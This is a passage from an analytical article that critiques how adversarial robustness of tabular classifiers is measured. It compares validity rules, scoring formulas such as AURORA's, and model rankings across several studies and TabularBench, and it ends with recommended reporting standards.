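On phishing pages, the neural network's accuracy after repair was 42.0% at the smallest budget. The study's table of results does not include $v$, the share of pages that were valid after repair. If $v$ was 95%, about 55% of all pages were both valid and misclassified, but if $v$ was 50%, only 29% were.

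The study concludes that kernel machines are more robust than the neural network on the phishing and bank data, but even taken at face value, its results support this for only one of the two kernel machines on each dataset. On the phishing data, the recursive feature machine beat the network at every budget (63.5% to 42.0% at the smallest), while kernel ridge regression did worse than the network at two of the three budgets. On the bank data, kernel ridge regression beat the network at every budget, while the recursive feature machine did worse than the network at the two smaller budgets.

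### Which rules stand behind the word "valid"

A valid success rate also depends on which rules the researchers chose to enforce. The 2025 literature review by Dyrmishi and colleagues counted those rules in 53 studies that propose new attacks on tabular models.

| Rules enforced | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Types, ranges and category encodings | 38 |
| Immutable columns | 33 |
| Relations between columns | 28 |
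| All three | 13 |

(The counts don't quite fit together. The review also lists five studies that enforce only types and ranges and five that enforce only relations. At least 48 studies would then have to enforce some rule, but its own total is 44.)

Only about a quarter of the studies enforce all three kinds of rule, so a record that counts as "feasible" in one study may break a rule that another enforces. Of the 28 studies that address relations, 19 enforce them explicitly, with a solver, a penalty or a repair step. The other nine rely on indirect methods, mostly generative models trained to produce typical-looking records. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite work by Stoian and others in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

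The review leaves out studies that apply existing attacks or focus on defences, but many published robustness numbers come from those studies. For example, *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) attacks a neural network for credit default with PGD and its one-step relative, FGSM. FGSM lowered the network's ROC AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. The abstract attributes the damage to "plausibility-bounded perturbations" and reports a resulting rise of about 5% in expected portfolio loss.

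The bound is looser than that phrase suggests. Baviskar defines a step that returns values to their permitted ranges and keeps fixed categories fixed, but the step is optional in FGSM, and the formula for PGD enforces only the perturbation budget. Neither attack includes a relation like the repayment formula. Baviskar's listed metrics omit the share of valid records, so the fall in AUC is best read as unchecked. It also reflects changes that make good borrowers look risky, which no applicant would want.

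By contrast, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues enforces the repayment formula, valid categories and immutable columns during the attack. It also reports how much each protocol changes the result.

### One intrusion detector, scored 73 and 13

Researchers also disagree about whether robustness tests overstate or understate vulnerability. Silva and colleagues, who released a testing tool called AURORA in November 2026, conclude that conventional tests may overestimate a model's vulnerability. But a test in their own experiment makes a weak model look robust.

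One study tested CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, on network intrusion data with four columns: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The model classified 99.3% of 1,000 test records correctly. Two attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary, each ran once in their original form and once in a constrained form that rounds the byte counts and restores a single value in each categorical column after the search ends. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, varies numbers within intervals taken from the data and swaps whole categories.

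| Attack | Respects column types | Predictions changed | After AURORA's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | no | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | yes | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary | no | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| Boundary, constrained | yes | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| A2PM | yes | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Most of the unconstrained examples were plainly impossible. Values for the connection state, which can only be 0 or 1, went as high as 247,739. The constrained version of HopSkipJump changed about half as many predictions as the unconstrained version, which supports the claim that a success rate exaggerates what that attack can do when nobody checks whether the examples are possible.

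A2PM changed 89.2% of the predictions while respecting the column types, so under these rules the unchecked figure of 81.8%, if anything, slightly understated the model's weakness.

AURORA then combines three percentages into a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more robust model:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{S + M + D}{3}$$

$S$ is the success rate of attacks that aim for a particular class, $M$ is the share of predictions that changed, and $D$ is the relative loss of accuracy. AURORA discounts $S$ and $M$, but not $D$, when the altered records are implausible. The worst-case score uses the highest value of each across all the attacks. Silva and colleagues report the scores of 73 and 13, and the scores in the other two rows below come from applying their formula to their results.

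| Attacks used | $S$ | $M$ | $D$ | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, discounted | 0.14 | 0.12 | 81.07 | 73 |
| Unconstrained, no discount | 100 | 81.8 | 81.07 | 12 |
| Constrained, without A2PM | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 55.5 |
| Constrained, with A2PM | 84.53 | 89.2 | 88.62 | 13 |

Someone who tested this model with unconstrained attacks and discounted the implausible examples would call it "robust", the tool's label for a score of 73, while someone who used A2PM would call it "not robust". Silva and colleagues present the 73 as a warning about unsuitable attacks. This is compatible with their claim about overstated vulnerability, because HopSkipJump's success rate was exaggerated before the implausible examples were discounted, but the discounted rate did not show how vulnerable the model was to A2PM.

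The rules explain just part of the 60-point gap, because only the constrained set includes A2PM. Without A2PM, the constrained attacks give 55.5 instead of 13, so about 43 of the 60 points come from adding one attack that suits the data. The raw unconstrained score of 12 is close to 13 by coincidence.

The discounted 0.12% also looks like a count of valid records, but it isn't one. AURORA measures the median distance between original and altered records, 147.22 for unconstrained HopSkipJump, and compares it with a plausibility threshold of 4.03. The excess $x$ is 143.19, and for an excess this large the discount factor is

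$$\frac{4.03}{20\,(x - 4.03/2)} \approx 0.0014$$

Multiplying 81.8% by this factor gives 0.12%. The factor reduces all of the attack's successes equally, whether or not each record is valid. The extra penalty for invalid categories applies only beyond the threshold, so a connection with no state, which has a distance of 1, would keep its full weight.

The threshold is also loose for category changes. An attack can switch both the protocol and the connection state, as constrained HopSkipJump typically did. AURORA does not check whether the two are compatible, so a record may combine UDP with a reset, which only TCP connections have. Silva and colleagues leave such dependencies to future work.

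### Rankings that return to the clean data

Many readers use robustness numbers to choose between models, and filtering can change that choice. Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack on a neural network, the tree model XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages their predictions with those of a logistic regression. The table ranks the three attacked models by PR-AUC.

| Dataset | Order under the unconstrained attack | Order after filtering |
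|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | network 0.109, ensemble 0.063, XGBoost 0.037 | XGBoost 0.548, ensemble 0.516, network 0.432 |
| LCLD | XGBoost 0.179, ensemble 0.139, network 0.121 | ensemble 0.367, XGBoost 0.360, network 0.305 |
| Sparkov | XGBoost 0.109, ensemble 0.074, network 0.003 | XGBoost 0.678, network 0.625, ensemble 0.507 |

Filtering completely reverses the order on IEEE-CIS, changes the winner on the loan data, and changes second and third place on Sparkov. The order on CCFD stays the same because that dataset has no rules to filter by. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the protocol affects model selection.

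The ranking by filtered scores may simply be the ranking without any attack. The neural network's filtered scores are 0.432, 0.305 and 0.625, compared with 0.433, 0.308 and 0.626 on unaltered data. The code seems to restore the original record wherever the altered one is invalid, as it did for CAPGD, so filtered scores are computed largely on unaltered records.

Zeng and colleagues do not publish the scores of XGBoost and the ensemble on unaltered data, so the filtered scores can't be compared with them directly, but the spread of the results offers an indirect test. On Sparkov, only 1.4% of the ensemble's altered records were valid. If the filtered score were computed from those alone, it would rest on about 360 payments, roughly two of them fraudulent, and should vary widely between random seeds. Its standard deviation is only 0.079, compared with standard deviations of around 0.2 on CCFD,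 where the test set has about ten frauds. The ensemble's filtered score is therefore very probably close to its clean score too, and the same reasoning applies to XGBoost on IEEE-CIS, where 3.2% of the altered records were valid.

Neither the filtered ranking nor the unconstrained ranking for IEEE-CIS shows which model best withstands valid attacks. A bank that followed the filtered ranking would in effect choose the model that performs best when not attacked. With the unconstrained ranking, it would choose between three models that had all lost most of their ability to rank frauds, largely on records that could not exist.

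A separate table on defences gives scores for the network and the ensemble under the protocol with both repair and mask. The network scores much higher on IEEE-CIS (0.412 to 0.030) and Sparkov (0.501 to 0.093), and the two are level on loans. That would make the ensemble a poor choice on IEEE-CIS, despite its filtered score of 0.516. But Zeng and colleagues don't say which attack they used on the ensemble, and its XGBoost component has no gradients for CAPGD to use.

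Rankings from a single attack are unreliable even when no rules constrain the attack. On CCFD, XGBoost ranked first under Square Attack with a score of 0.774, but its score fell to 0.002 under HopSkipJump. The paper states no perturbation budget for HopSkipJump, so larger input changes may explain part of the difference.

### What a shared benchmark fixes

TabularBench removes some of this variation by testing every model on the same datasets, under the same rules, with CAA as the standard attack. Simonetto and colleagues looked for public, real-world datasets with two classes and known relations between columns, and found only five: LCLD, CTU-13, URL, WiDS and the malware collection. The benchmark trains each of five neural network designs with and without adversarial examples, and with one of six kinds of synthetic data or none, which makes 70 models per dataset.

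The TabularBench leaderboard opened in 2024 with more than 200 evaluations and accepts new models and defences. Its original entries were all neural networks, and included neither the tree models that many lenders use nor tabular foundation models. In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues still described TabularBench as the closest general-purpose benchmark to their own.

Models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely in robustness when tested under the same settings. On phishing addresses, the five designs score between 92.5% and 94.4% without an attack, but between 8.9% and 58.0% under CAA. Simonetto and colleagues also found no relation, for models with ordinary training, between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones. Readers therefore can't convert a score under unconstrained attacks into one under constrained attacks, or use it to rank models.

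TabularBench concludes that disregarding the rules "overstates robustness", which sounds like the opposite of what Silva and colleagues claim. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different ways of counting invalid outputs. TabularBench counts them as failed attacks, so an attack that ignores the rules makes a model look safer than it is. Silva and colleagues criticise tests that count them as successes.

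A standard attack makes scores comparable, but they can still all be too high. TabularBench gives RLN a robust accuracy of 94.1% on botnet traffic, almost exactly its result in the CAA paper after 100 generations of search. After 1,000 generations, RLN's accuracy was zero. Simonetto and colleagues call all the malware classifiers "completely robust" and leave them out of their later tests of defences. MoEvA2 had earlier found valid adversarial examples for 39.30% of the files it attacked in the same collection, though against a random forest. The neural networks may be safer than the random forest, or the dataset's 24,222 columns may be too many for the standard search.

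The accuracies in TabularBench also seem to cover only the class that attackers want to escape. After adversarial training, TabNet's ordinary accuracy on botnet traffic is 0.2%. A detector that called everything normal would classify 99.3% of all records correctly, so the 0.2% must be the share of botnet records that TabNet catches. A model that flagged everything would score 100% on this measure, with or without an attack. On phishing addresses, adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy from 11.0% to 91.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered phishing addresses also rose, from 93.4% to 99.5%. Some of the gain in robust accuracy could come from flagging more addresses of every kind, and we would need a false-alarm rate to tell how much.

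### The minimum a paper should report

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting five figures together: PR-AUC without an attack, PR-AUC under attack, the share of altered records that are valid, the number of valid flips, and the share of all flips that are valid. This is a good set for rare events such as fraud, but it lacks the number of records attacked, without which nobody can calculate a success rate. A fuller minimum would be:

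- **Four counts for each attack:** how many records the researchers attacked, how many altered records the model misclassified, how many were valid, and how many were both. All four figures in the opening example follow from these.
- **Performance without an attack**, for every model and every hardened version of it, including false alarms.
- **The rules themselves**, with their source and the share of genuine records that satisfy them.
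- **The attacker's limits:** the mutable columns, the distance measure and the budget.
- **At least one attack that uses the rules during its search**, with the length of the search and the result of a longer one.
- **For a defence, an attack that played no part in the training.** Adversarial training raised the loan network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, but CAPGD supplied both the training examples and the test.
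- **The code.** Dyrmishi and colleagues found public code for only 21 of the 61 attacks in their review.

The opening example meets only the first of these requirements. It supports the statement that at least 0.5% of the records have a valid adversarial example. The other 99.5% may be safe, or they may be vulnerable to an attack that takes the rules into account.
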